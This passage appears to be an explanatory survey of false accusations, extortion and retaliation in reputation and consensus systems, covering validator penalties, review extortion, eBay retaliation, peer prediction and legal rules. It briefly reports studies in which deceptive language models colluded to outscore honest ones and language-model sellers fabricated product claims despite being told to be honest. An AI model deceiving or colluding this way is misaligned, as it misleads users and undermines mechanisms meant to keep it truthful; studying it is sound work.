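Losses like these can drive honest validators away. If the network divides a fixed total reward among those who remain, an attacker that drives out the other 50 validators raises its income from $5,000 to $10,000. Buterin suggests limiting how fast validators can leave, so that attackers have to keep paying while the community organises a response. The limit would also trap the victims for longer.

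In *The governance / fairness tradeoff in Casper*, an online discussion of an early Ethereum design, Buterin considers punishing only the validators who seem to be offline. This spares bystanders but puts the whole penalty on anyone whose messages an attacker has blocked. He proposes a compromise in which both groups would pay for small faults, but the validators who appear online could lose only a limited amount in a serious dispute. The victims could then start a separate version of the blockchain, and users would decide which version to trust.

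Another participant suggested letting validators send disguised messages that would later prove they had been online. The same participant then noticed that a validator could block its own ordinary messages and use the disguised ones to frame the others. Nobody in the discussion fully solved this problem.

### Punishing only what the evidence can prove

Another approach is to reserve heavy penalties for faults that only one party could have committed. If a validator signs two contradictory votes, the signatures prove it, and no rival could have produced them without the validator's secret key. As eth2book's *Part 2* explains, Ethereum confiscates part of a validator's deposit, a penalty called slashing, only after someone puts evidence of the offence on the blockchain. An innocent validator is safe from this penalty as long as its key and software are secure. But if somebody ignores its messages,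 that party may go unpunished, because ignoring a message leaves no signed evidence.

Ethereum also has an "inactivity leak", which gradually drains the deposits of validators who seem to be absent. *Babylon* (2022) shows that honest validators can lose money this way if an attacker builds a version of the blockchain on which they appear inactive.

*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) identifies when a network can assign blame for a stall without convicting anyone innocent. For standard designs, the network must be reliable more than half of the time, and attackers must control fewer than half of the participants. The basic idea is that a majority never blames an honest participant during a reliable period, so if most periods are reliable, anyone whom a majority blames in more than half of all periods must be an attacker.

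An attacker can make it harder to tell who is at fault by ignoring only a few participants and behaving normally towards everyone else. In *Vigil*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on what outsiders can establish in such cases. For example, a network of 31 computers might have to tolerate up to eight dishonest ones. If eight computers report that another, Max, never contacted them, Max may have ignored them or all eight may be lying. On a perfectly reliable network, a ninth complaint would prove that Max ignored at least one computer, since at least one of the nine must be honest.

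However, real networks lose messages by accident. In Cheng and colleagues' tests with 2% of messages lost, 91.2% of honest computers were falsely accused when the number of accusations required was just above the number of possible liars. Requiring accusations from a majority reduced that share to 0.002%.

Each computer in Vigil publishes a signed list of the votes it received, so that a majority can reach a verdict. A link between two computers counts only if both confirm it, and the honest computers accuse any computer with too few links. In one configuration of the 31-computer network, a dishonest computer can ignore up to ten honest ones without punishment, but ignoring an eleventh leads to a majority accusation. In the smaller attacks, the other computers pass on the missing votes, so the ignored computers can keep working even though no computer is punished.

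## Threats, extortion and retaliation

Unlike a provoked sanction, which leaves a record of the penalty, a successful threat may leave no record, because the target pays or keeps quiet and the accuser never files the report. Barron and Guo (2020) use game theory in *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* to show that such threats can destroy the cooperation that public complaints normally support.

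One example is a network of Airbnb hosts who changed guests' accommodation at the last minute. Guests could ask for a refund, but the hosts wrote scathing reviews of those who complained. Since bad reviews make it harder to rent from other hosts, many guests had good reason to accept the change.

### A worker who threatens to report the employer

In Barron and Guo's model, one employer deals with a long series of workers and meets each of them once. Every meeting has three steps:

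1. The worker chooses how hard to work and tells the employer which report will follow each possible payment.
2. The employer decides how much to pay. No contract obliges it to pay anything.
3. The worker publishes the report. Later workers can read it, but they never see the work, the threat or the payment.

If the work is worth *e* to the employer and the worker needs *c*(*e*) to make up for the effort, a payment of *s* leaves the employer with *e* − *s* and the worker with *s* − *c*(*e*). The employer values a dollar in the next round at δ dollars now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

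Suppose that doing the job properly is worth $100 to the employer and costs the worker $60 in effort, while doing nothing has no value or cost. If workers never make threats, their reports can keep the employer honest. The employer pays $60 to each worker who does the job, and if it ever fails to pay, the worker reports it and no later worker makes any effort. The employer earns $40 per worker as long as it keeps paying, so a bad report costs it 40δ/(1 − δ) in future profit, where δ is its discount factor. If δ is 0.6 or more, that loss is at least as large as the $60 the employer would save by not paying.

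If workers can make threats, one of them can do nothing and demand $59, promising a bad report otherwise. The employer would have paid $60 to avoid the same report, so it pays. The worker gains $59, whereas an honest worker's pay only makes up for the effort. Every worker can do this, so nobody works. The employer then has no future profit to lose, so it no longer fears bad reports and stops paying. Barron and Guo prove that the only equilibrium has no effort and no pay in any round.

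They trace the problem to the worker's leverage, which is the most that a worker can cost the employer by choosing one report over another:

*L* = δ/(1 − δ) × (*Π*₁ − *Π*₀)

Here *Π*₁ and *Π*₀ are the employer's average future profits per round after the most and least favourable reports. A worker can extract almost *L* with or without doing the job. Making bad reports more damaging doesn't help, because it strengthens honest workers and extortionists equally.

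The proof assumes that workers carry out their threats, although a worker gains nothing by reporting an employer who has already refused to pay. Barron and Guo get similar results if the two sides bargain over the report, or if workers like to keep their word. Workers with a strict preference for telling the truth would not extort.

Most real groups presumably contain both honest people and extortionists. If the employer in the example pays everyone $60, its average profit per worker falls from $40 to $30 when 10% of the workers are extortionists, and to zero when 40% are. Honest workers suffer too, because an employer with less future profit to protect is less willing to pay them.

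### Why it helps to investigate the worker

When a worker accuses an employer of not paying, checking whether the employer paid usually doesn't help against extortion. If the employer turns down an extortionist, the investigation will confirm that it paid nothing but won't reveal whether the worker deserved anything. The extortionist therefore keeps as much leverage as an honest worker. Barron and Guo found exceptions only under narrow conditions, in which the employer is exactly indifferent between two payments. Even then, the employer is sometimes punished after behaving well.

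Investigating the worker's effort is more useful, even if the investigation makes mistakes. Suppose it finds evidence of good work for 90% of the workers who did the job and 30% of those who didn't, and later workers ignore any complaint without such evidence. If a complaint that counts costs the employer *L*, an honest worker can demand 0.9*L* and an extortionist 0.3*L*. Working is worthwhile if:

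0.9*L* − 60 ≥ 0.3*L*

This requires *L* to be at least $100. At that level, an honest worker collects $90 and keeps $30 after the cost of effort, the same amount an extortionist would get. The employer keeps only $10 of the $40 gain, so it has less to lose from a bad report, and cooperation requires δ to be at least 0.91 instead of 0.6.

On Airbnb, this would mean that the platform should check a host's apartment when the host complains about a guest. Barron and Guo warn that the guest would then have a reason to fabricate evidence that the apartment was bad.

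A continuing relationship can also protect the employer. Suppose each side would gain *v* more from staying on good terms than from falling out. The pair can then punish a lazy worker, punish an employer who cheats a hard worker, and reward an employer who refuses to pay a lazy one. Barron and Guo show that these three incentives can support work costing up to 3*v*, so the $60 job requires a relationship worth at least $20 to each side. Relationships at General Motors' plant in Fremont, California, seem to have been too weak to protect the employer in the 1980s, when workers used the threat of formal grievances to get away with absenteeism and drug use.

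### Review extortion

On Google Maps, people can gain leverage over a business they have never dealt with. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the man who demanded money from the Philadelphia restaurants called himself Alexander and was in Pakistan. Kay Dean, a former federal criminal investigator who runs the watchdog Fake Review Watch, told the newspaper that such scams are a cottage industry based mainly in Pakistan, India and Bangladesh, beyond the reach of American authorities.

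The extortionist can demand payment before or after posting reviews. In June 2025, Natalia Piper, who runs a contracting business in Los Angeles, received a WhatsApp message that read, "Got an order to post 20 reviews." According to Oman Observer's *Small businesses face a big threat* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report, replying to ask who had placed the order was enough to draw her into the scam. Posting first makes a threat more believable but gives the platform something to detect. If the owner pays after a message like the one Piper received, the public never sees a fake review.

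Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Taking Action On Recent One-Star Review Scams & Blackmail Threats* (2022) describes an earlier wave of these threats, in which scammers said they would leave restaurants one-star reviews unless the owners sent digital gift cards.

In November 2025, Google announced a form for reporting extortion (The Hacker News, 2025). Restaurant Technology News' *What Google's New Merchant Extortion Tool Means for Restaurant Operators* (2025) explains that owners can now report the demand itself and attach screenshots of the messages, instead of only flagging the reviews. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Negative Review Extortion Scams Reporting Form Seems To Work* (2025) quotes a victim who said on a forum that Google had removed all the fake reviews after a report through the form.

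The same user, quoted in Briefly's *Google Negative Review Extortion Scams Works*, noticed that the form asks for evidence, so a victim may have to keep talking until the extortionist clearly asks for money. But Google's advice, quoted in Briefly's *Google Business Profile New Report Negative Review Extortion Scams*, is not to engage with extortionists at all. Google adds that paying can encourage further demands and doesn't guarantee that the reviews will disappear.

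The scam continued after the form appeared. The Washington Times (2026) reported in January that scammers were moving owners to private messaging apps and threatening to post more bad reviews unless the owners paid. Barron and Guo note that Etsy and TripAdvisor, which both ban extortion through reviews, admit they can do little about threats made outside their own messaging systems. In September 2026, Map Observer's *Fighting the Google Review Extortion Scam* (2026) was still directing owners to Google's form. The pause on new reviews that Google announced in April 2026 may limit the damage from a sudden attack, but it doesn't help an owner who pays before the attack starts.

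False copyright notices could back up the same kind of demand.

### Retaliation on eBay

People can sometimes threaten potential accusers without sending a message, because the accusers can see what happened to earlier ones. Until spring 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and each rating appeared immediately. Buyers usually had more to complain about, since they paid before the seller shipped anything. But a seller could respond to a negative rating by giving the buyer one too, and about 65% of traders both bought and sold, so a bad rating received as a buyer could hurt them later as a seller.

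Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, analysed about 700,000 eBay transactions from seven countries. Sellers left a rating 87% of the time if the buyer had already left one, and 51% of the time otherwise. When both ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn, the seller's came second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers typically took less than a day to answer a negative rating with one of their own, but about three days to give a negative rating to a buyer who had left a positive one.

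Sellers could also use retaliation to get the original complaint removed. eBay withdrew ratings if both parties agreed, so a seller who had retaliated with a negative rating could offer to withdraw it if the buyer withdrew theirs.

Visible retaliation was rare, occurring in less than 1.2% of the transactions in which both sides left ratings. Fear of retaliation seems to have done more damage, because unhappy buyers left no rating or waited for the seller to rate first. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay transactions, but only 1% to 2% of buyers' ratings in their American and German samples were neutral, negative or withdrawn. The 21% estimate depends on assumptions about why people stay silent, but the gap is very large.

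Bolton and colleagues then tested two alternatives in a laboratory market with 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, a seller auctioned a good to three potential buyers and then chose what quality to deliver. One group used eBay's open system. In another, the two ratings appeared simultaneously, so neither side could respond to the other's rating. In a third, the ratings stayed open, but buyers could also rate the quality from 1 to 5, and the seller saw only the average of these extra ratings.

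| | Open ratings | Simultaneous release | Open ratings plus a one-sided rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | About 50% | About 80% | About 80% |
| Gains from trade, compared with open ratings | – | 16% higher | 27% higher |

Both changes made scores more informative, because buyers became harsher about goods of middling quality. Only the 27% improvement was statistically significant.

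Evidence from real markets also fits this, though less closely. In 2005, RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, began releasing both sides' ratings at the same time. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, which suggests that people had stopped copying or responding to each other's ratings. But the average rating hardly changed, and programmers received fewer ratings.

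In 2007, eBay added one-sided ratings of details such as delivery speed and the accuracy of the description. It published only averages, and only after a seller had received at least ten ratings. About 15% of buyers who gave the lowest detailed ratings still gave the seller a positive public rating, perhaps to avoid retaliation. Sellers retaliated against 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 47% of buyers who left a negative public rating.

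### Punishing people who cooperate

Economists have also studied retaliation in public goods games, where each player can contribute to a project that benefits the whole group. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds. Each round, every player received 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so contributing raised the group's total earnings but lowered the contributor's own.

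The students also played a version with punishment. After seeing everyone's contributions, a player could spend one token to take three from someone else, a griefing ratio of 3. Nobody learned who had punished them.

In every city, some students punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment, and in some cities it was as severe as the punishment of free-riders. Contributions were much lower in cities with more antisocial punishment (a correlation of −0.90). The option to punish raised the average contribution in Boston from 9.3 tokens to 18.0, but in Athens the average was 6.4 tokens without the option and 5.7 with it. The option clearly or probably increased contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

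Revenge is one likely reason people punish cooperators. Students who had been punished in one round tended to punish cooperators more in the next. They couldn't identify their punishers, but cooperators were the most likely suspects. Other motives may have contributed, such as resentment of people whose generosity made others look bad. This antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms against behavior such as tax evasion, though samples of students from 16 cities can't show what caused the difference.

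In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let players see who had punished them and retaliate. Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups without punishment.

*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), an earlier version of the study, describes groups that changed every round. Players punished someone in only 136 of 1,080 possible cases. Their targets struck back a quarter of the time, usually with at least equal force. Contributions in the last round averaged 3.1 units out of 20, compared with 1.8 without punishment and 9.3 in a separate session where targets couldn't strike back. That session had only 12 students, who were more cooperative even before punishment became possible, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of retaliation.

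The players who retaliated against a stranger had little to gain, because the groups changed and nobody could build a reputation for toughness. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) had teams of three discuss their decisions and found that the motives were mainly emotional. The threat of angry retaliation can therefore deter accusers even where a calculating person would not retaliate.

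### What a clean record proves

A seller with no complaints may have treated customers well or frightened them into silence. Suppose 10% of sellers are cheats, and that cheats disappoint 30% of their customers while honest sellers disappoint 2%. If every disappointed customer complains, an honest seller has an 82% chance of completing ten sales without a complaint, and a cheat has about a 3% chance. A seller with no complaints after ten sales then has a 0.4% chance of being a cheat.

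Now suppose cheats intimidate nine out of ten of the customers they disappoint into staying silent. Only 3% of their customers then complain, so a cheat has a 74% chance of keeping a clean record for ten sales. The chance that a seller with a clean record is a cheat rises to 9%. The onlooker already knew that 10% of all sellers were cheats, so a clean record is now almost useless.

Intimidation could also mislead the DeepMind norm classifiers, which count every decision not to sanction as approval. In the earlier example, an attacker needed 721 false sanctions to excuse free-riding. Free-riders could get the same result by scaring other agents out of 181 of the 200 honest sanctions against them. The remaining 19 sanctions in 2,000 encounters would be a rate of 0.95%, below the 1% rate for everything else. Checking those 19 would not expose the intimidation, since all of them would be genuine.

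If a site shows how many sales and ratings each seller has, an unusually large number of unrated sales may be a warning sign. But many satisfied customers don't leave ratings either, so an onlooker needs to know how often customers normally leave them.

### Protecting honest accusers

Simultaneous release stops people from answering a bad rating with one of their own, but it delays warnings. A dishonest seller can withhold its own rating so that the buyer's complaint stays hidden until the deadline. MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, kept ratings hidden for 21 days. A seller there who made ten sales a day could have cheated 210 buyers before the first complaint appeared. Simultaneous release also doesn't prevent other forms of retaliation. The Airbnb hosts could still have punished guests who asked for refunds, because they knew about the request before they wrote the review.

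Anonymity makes it harder to retaliate against a particular accuser, but the experiments in 16 cities suggest that targets may then take revenge on whoever seems most likely to have complained. A seller with only three customers that week can probably guess who it was. Publishing only averages, as eBay did with its detailed ratings, helps to prevent this, but a new seller's first nine customers can't use those ratings to warn anyone. Hiding names also protects false accusers, because readers can no longer compare what each account has posted.

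One-sided ratings prevent sellers from retaliating, at least on the site itself, but they also remove a reason to leave ratings. On Amazon's German site, where in practice only buyers rate, sellers reported receiving ratings for about 41% of sales, compared with roughly 70% on eBay. One-sided ratings also give buyers the kind of leverage that workers have in Barron and Guo's model. A buyer can demand an undeserved refund, and the seller can't warn other sellers about it.

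Bolton and colleagues heard complaints from eBay sellers about blackmail by buyers but judged that dishonest sellers were the bigger problem. Their laboratory market couldn't test this, because the software collected the buyers' payments automatically and sellers had no way to give refunds. The 27% gain from one-sided ratings may therefore be too high an estimate for markets where buyers can make demands after the sale.

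## Checking accusations and penalising false ones

A platform that can't keep liars out can still try to make lying unprofitable by demanding evidence, giving less weight to accusers with a poor record, or fining those it catches lying. These measures also deter some honest accusers, especially those who know they might be wrong.

### When a false accusation pays

Suppose a false accusation succeeds with probability *p* and earns its author *G* when it does. Filing it costs *k*. With probability *q*, the platform exposes the lie and fines the accuser *F*. On average, lying is profitable when:

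*pG* > *k* + *qF*

If *p* is 0.3, *G* is $100, *k* is $1 and *q* is 0.5, the liar expects to gain $30 and to pay $1 plus half the fine. The fine has to exceed $58 for the liar to lose money on average.

An honest accuser who makes a mistake risks the same fine. Suppose that reporting an offence is worth $5 to a witness who is wrong 20% of the time, and that the platform exposes half of all false accusations, whether they are mistakes or lies. With a $58 fine, the witness expects to lose 0.2 × 0.5 × 58 = $5.80, so they stay silent. A witness who is wrong only 10% of the time expects to lose $2.90, so they report.

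Better detection alone doesn't help the careless witness. The smallest fine that deters the liar is (*pG* − *k*)/*q*, so a witness with error rate *e* expects to lose:

*e* × *q* × (*pG* − *k*)/*q* = *e*(*pG* − *k*)

The chance of exposure doesn't change the average fine per false report, because a higher chance allows a proportionally smaller fine. A platform that exposed every false report instead of half could halve the fine to $29, but the witness would pay it twice as often.

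Separating lies from mistakes does help. If the platform fined honest mistakes only a quarter as often as lies, the careless witness would expect to lose $1.45 and would report. Checking accusations before acting on them also helps, because it lowers *p*. If only 10% of lies succeeded, a fine just above $18 would be enough, and the same witness would expect to lose $1.80.

The platform must also be able to collect the fine. Someone who can abandon an account worth $10 has only $10 to lose, however large the fine is. The platform would then have to reduce the liar's chance of success to 6%, unless it took deposits in advance.

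### Proof of interaction

Requiring proof that the accuser dealt with the target raises the cost of lying. On Expedia, a rival hotel has to pay for a night before it can post a fake review. In the example above, a cost of more than $30 would deter the liar even without a fine. Genuine guests have already paid for their room, so the requirement costs them almost nothing.

However, requiring a receipt prevents people who never became customers from reporting what they know. A diner who sees a rat and leaves before ordering has no receipt, and neither does an employee who knows that the kitchen reuses old food.

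The requirement also works badly when attackers can get refunds, as the hostile buyers in the British seller's complaint may have done. A receipt proves only that a sale took place, not whether the goods were defective.

Platforms can also ask accusers to describe or document the offence. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) had 2,936 Americans report inappropriate posts using one of 54 versions of a reporting form. Participants felt they had more of a say when the form included a text box for explaining their objection, and found the process more transparent when the form displayed the community's guidelines. In their comments, participants also wanted platforms to stop people from using reports to take down acceptable posts.

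The experiment measured opinions of the forms, so it can't show whether a text box makes reports more accurate. But a written explanation gives the platform something to check. Provenance serves only tasting menus, so the review about a cold delivery was easier to disprove than a one-star rating without text would have been.

### Giving proven raters more influence

A platform can also judge accusers by how accurate they have been. The influence limiter, an algorithm from 2007, does this for recommender systems, which use past ratings to predict what each reader will like. As Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, explain, it works in four steps:

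1. The software records how much each new rating changes its prediction for a particular reader.
2. If the reader later rates the item, the software calculates whether that change made the prediction more or less accurate.
3. The rater gains credit for reducing the error and loses credit for increasing it.
4. The software limits the rater's next change so that the worst possible damage is no more than the rater's accumulated credit plus a small starting allowance.

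The designer chooses the number of fake identities to prepare for, *n*, and the total damage to tolerate, *c*. Each rater's starting allowance is *c*/*n*. No rater can do more net damage than its allowance, so an attacker with *n* identities can't do more than *c*.

In a simplified example, error is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. Suppose *c* is 1 and *n* is 100, which gives each new rater an allowance of 0.01. The software predicts a 50% chance that a reader will like a restaurant, and a new rater gives it a bad rating. If the software relied entirely on that rating, its prediction would fall to zero. If the reader then liked the restaurant, the squared error would be 1 instead of 0.25, so the rating would have done 0.75 of damage. With an allowance of 0.01, the rating can lower the prediction only to about 49%.

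If the rating turns out to be right, the rater's credit grows by nearly 0.01, which almost doubles the limit. If every prediction starts at 50%, a rater who is always right gains influence as follows:

| Correct ratings so far | Lowest prediction that the next rating can produce |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 6 | 19% |
| 8 | 0% |

The algorithm therefore discards most of a good rater's information at first. Resnick and Sami prove that the total information it discards from each honest rater grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*/*c*. In the example, preparing for 10,000 fake identities instead of 100 would raise the number of correct ratings needed for full influence from 8 to 15.

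Resnick and Sami also prove that no algorithm with the same protection can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case. A random guesser can look like an expert until there are many ratings to compare, so a system that limits the influence of guessers has to limit that of experts too. A system that could withstand unlimited fake identities would therefore have to ignore everyone's ratings.

The guarantee protects readers better than it protects any one target. An attacker can rate eight restaurants accurately, then use the influence gained to lie about a rival. The reader may be no worse off overall, but the rival gets no benefit from the eight accurate ratings. However, a hundred fake accounts can't all earn credit by repeating the same correct opinion, because only ratings that improve the current prediction earn credit.

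Successful slander can also go undetected, because readers who avoid the restaurant never rate it and the software then can't calculate the damage. Resnick and Sami list this selection bias as a problem for future work. Their measure of damage also leaves out the effect of a false rating on later predictions about other items.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a later protocol that limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do when people decide whether to deal with one another. The worst-case loss to an honest user doesn't depend on the number of users. The guarantee also holds for several groups with incompatible tastes at once, so honest people don't need to agree about what deserves disapproval.

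Systems that rely on track records suit regular reviewers better than people with one serious complaint. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudulent seller may never have rated anything before, so the influence limiter would give their warning almost no weight.

### Paying accusers who agree with each other

The influence limiter works only if ratings can eventually be checked. Peer prediction is a family of methods for cases where nobody can check them. These methods pay people according to how well their reports match, or help to predict, what others say about the same thing.

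*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) uses the example of a client choosing a plumber. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of their clients and bad ones satisfy 15%, and the client believes there is an 80% chance the plumber is good. A client who receives good work should therefore expect an 87% chance that another client will be satisfied. After bad work, that probability is 39%.

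A website compares the reports of two clients. It pays $1.54 for a favourable report that matches the other one and $2.62 for an unfavourable report that matches, but nothing if they disagree. If the other client is honest, the average payments are:

| | Reports good work | Reports bad work |
|---|---|---|
| Received good work | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Received bad work | $0.60 | $1.60 |

Honesty pays $1 more in both cases, even though the website never learns how good the plumber is.

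The scheme fails if the clients coordinate. When everyone is honest, the average payment is about $1.40. If they all agree to complain whatever happens, every report matches and each client gets $2.62, so the website would be paying a sanction ring to ruin an honest plumber. Agreeing to always praise the plumber also pays more than honesty, at $1.54.

Jurca and Faltings solve part of this problem by comparing at least four reports. Under their rule, a client earns a large payment only when all but one of the other reports agree with the client's own. Unanimous reports, such as four identical complaints, earn little or nothing. Even good plumbers sometimes disappoint people, so the plumber's honest clients would collect the larger payment about 24% of the time after good work and 23% after bad work.

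How much a payment rule can achieve depends on how well the colluders can coordinate:

| If all the clients may collude | What a payment rule can achieve |
|---|---|
| They agree in advance to follow the same strategy and can't share the money | Honesty can be the only stable strategy |
| They agree in advance on different roles and can't share the money | Stable lies remain possible, but the rule can make at least one liar worse off than under honesty |
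| They compare experiences before reporting | No rule can make honesty strictly better for every client |
| They coordinate freely and share the money | No rule can prevent collusion |

One person with four accounts can coordinate the reports freely, since that person receives all the payments. They could file three complaints and one favourable report, so that each complaint agrees with two of the other three reports and earns the larger payment.

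The payments also have to outweigh what a liar can gain elsewhere. In the plumber example, honesty pays only $1 more than lying, but the liar in the opening example expects a net gain of $29 before any fine. The website would therefore have to multiply its payments by 29 and spend about $41 on the average honest report.

People with unusual but true complaints do badly under peer prediction. The method assumes clients are judging the same underlying quality. If a plumber is polite to most clients but overcharges the elderly, an elderly client who knows this will expect others to report good work, and can earn more by agreeing with them.

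People may not respond to peer-prediction payments as the theory predicts. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) cites a laboratory experiment in which participants told the truth more often for a fixed payment than for peer-prediction payments.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted the method for language models. A separate "expert" model predicts one participant's answer, both with and without being given another participant's answer. The other participant scores well if its answer makes the prediction more accurate. The expert doesn't need the correct answer, and even very small models worked well in this role.

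In one test with four participants, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored higher. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues conclude that guarantees against collusion remain difficult to provide. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of systems in which people assess one another, describes preventing all forms of collusion as probably impossible.

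### Forgiving a normal level of complaints

A platform can ignore a small number of complaints instead of trying to judge each one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, using simulated markets where language models wrote the product listings. Even when told to be honest, the models invented selling points 63% to 80% of the time under competitive pressure. The platform couldn't check the products and saw only complaints, some from satisfied buyers who had complained by mistake.

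The platform reduces a seller's reputation, *r*, by a penalty that the researchers call CARP:

penalty = *c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

Here *D* is the seller's complaint rate, *τ* is the tolerance and *c* sets the overall severity. Reputation runs from 0 to 1, which sellers see as zero to five stars. Satisfied buyers complain by mistake about 5% of the time, and the tolerance is 7.5%, so an honest seller with a typical complaint rate loses nothing.

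The value of *λ* is about 3.6, so the penalty is 4.6 times as severe for a five-star seller as for one with no stars. The harsher penalty compensates for fewer complaints. Buyers in the model check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so those misled by a five-star seller are less than a quarter as likely to complain as those misled by one with no stars.

Honest sellers kept 100% of their sales under CARP, compared with 89% without the tolerance, 91% with a flat penalty and 96% under each of three older reputation rules. CARP also gave the best overall results for consumers and honest sellers with all four language models tested.

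The penalty alone barely changed what dishonest merchants wrote. In the main comparison, the software also sent merchants a note when their reputation fell, telling them to undo whatever they had just changed. In a separate test, the penalty and a lasting version of this note together cut fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

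Yang and colleagues tested dishonest merchants, noisier complaints and merchants trying to stay just under the tolerance. They didn't test rivals who file false complaints, but the formula suggests what one could do.

An honest seller with 1,000 customers might receive 50 mistaken complaints. Another 25 false complaints from a rival would raise the complaint rate to 7.5%, and every complaint after that would hurt the seller. If each false complaint required a purchase, the rival would need 28 to reach 7.5%, because its orders would also add to the seller's sales.

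False complaints hurt the highest-rated sellers most. Suppose the rival files 75 of them without buying anything, which raises the complaint rate to 12.5%. If *c* is 1, a five-star seller loses about 1.2 stars, while a one-star seller with the same complaint rate loses about 0.4. The steeper penalty makes sense when the complaints come from misled buyers, who complain less about sellers they trust, but a rival can complain about a five-star seller as often as about any other.

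Small sellers are vulnerable even without an attack. A seller with 40 customers is penalised only after more than three complaints. If each customer has an independent 5% chance of complaining by mistake, an honest seller will exceed this limit in about 14% of rounds. When the seller has the expected two mistaken complaints, a rival needs to add only two more to trigger the penalty.

A higher tolerance would better protect honest sellers from false complaints, but it would also let cheats mislead more customers. In the example, doubling the tolerance from 7.5% to 15% would raise the number of false complaints needed to reach it from 25 to 100. If 30% of misled buyers complain, it would also raise the share of customers a cheat can mislead without a penalty from 10% to 40%.

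Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the normal rate of mistakes from sellers with few complaints. A group of dishonest sellers could inflate that estimate, and so raise the tolerance, by spreading false complaints across most of the market. This would take far more complaints than attacking one seller.

### Legal penalties

Laws against false accusations mostly avoid punishing honest mistakes by requiring repeated false accusations or some degree of knowledge that the accusation was false, but this also makes it harder to punish liars.

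| Rule | Who it covers | What triggers it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Anyone who files notices or complaints with an online platform | Frequent filings that are "manifestly unfounded" | The platform stops processing them for a while, after a warning |
| Section 512(f) of US copyright law | Anyone who sends a copyright notice | A significant claim that the sender knows is false | Damages and legal fees |
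| The US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule on fake reviews | Businesses | Writing, selling or paying for certain fake reviews | Civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation |

Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* gives the text of Article 23, which requires platforms to suspend people who abuse the reporting system. Platforms must also assess each case individually, according to legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*. A person who files one bad report is unlikely to be suspended, and so is an attacker who uses a new identity for each report.

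In practice, platforms have used the rule almost entirely against people who contest moderation decisions. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a compilation of the largest platforms' own reports, counts 438 suspensions for unfounded notices in the second half of 2025 and 1,654,304 for unfounded complaints, which are mainly appeals against a platform's decisions. YouTube imposed more than nine-tenths of the suspensions for complaints. Suspensions for false notices may be few because such notices are rare, because platforms fail to recognise them, or because platforms deal with them under their own terms of service.

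False notices could do a lot of harm because platforms handle so many so quickly. In the first half of 2025, Google received 930,825 defamation notices from the EU about content on Google Maps, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). It processed about two-thirds of all legal notices about Maps without human involvement and typically acted in less than a day. A defamation notice against a review is an accusation against the reviewer, so a business could use one to remove an honest complaint, though the totals don't show how often this happens.

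Public enforcement of the Digital Services Act has been slower. The consultancy KPMG counted 15 investigations by the European Commission. Three had concluded, two with binding commitments and one with a fine.

Section 512(f) leaves enforcement mainly to the victims of false copyright notices, who have to sue. In 2004, the voting-machine company Diebold agreed to pay $125,000 after a court found that it had knowingly misrepresented its copyright claims over leaked emails. Later court decisions made such cases difficult to win. Stephanie Lenz sued Universal Music in 2007 over a notice against a short video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. In 2015, an appeals court said that copyright owners must consider whether a use is legal before sending a notice, but that a sincere belief that the use is illegal is enough, even if that belief is unreasonable. The two sides settled in 2018. Google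 also relied on section 512(f) in its 2023 lawsuit over thousands of allegedly fraudulent notices.

The 2024 rule on fake reviews forbids businesses to pay for reviews that express a particular opinion, positive or negative, so it covers attacks on rivals as well as self-praise. It also forbids certain threats against reviewers. In December 2025, the Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations.

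Large penalties can deter people even when enforcement is rare. A $50,000 penalty would outweigh the $29 expected gain in the opening example if the chance of paying it were more than about 1 in 1,700. But the chance may be close to zero for an anonymous extortionist in another country, and then the size of the penalty hardly matters.

### Appeals

An appeal lets the target challenge a wrong decision, and many appeals succeed. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* found that the largest platforms that published outcomes fully or partly reversed their original decisions in 39% of the 45 million appeals they decided in the second half of 2025. The rate varied from 10% at YouTube to 94% at the online shop SHEIN. People who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, so these figures aren't error rates for all decisions.

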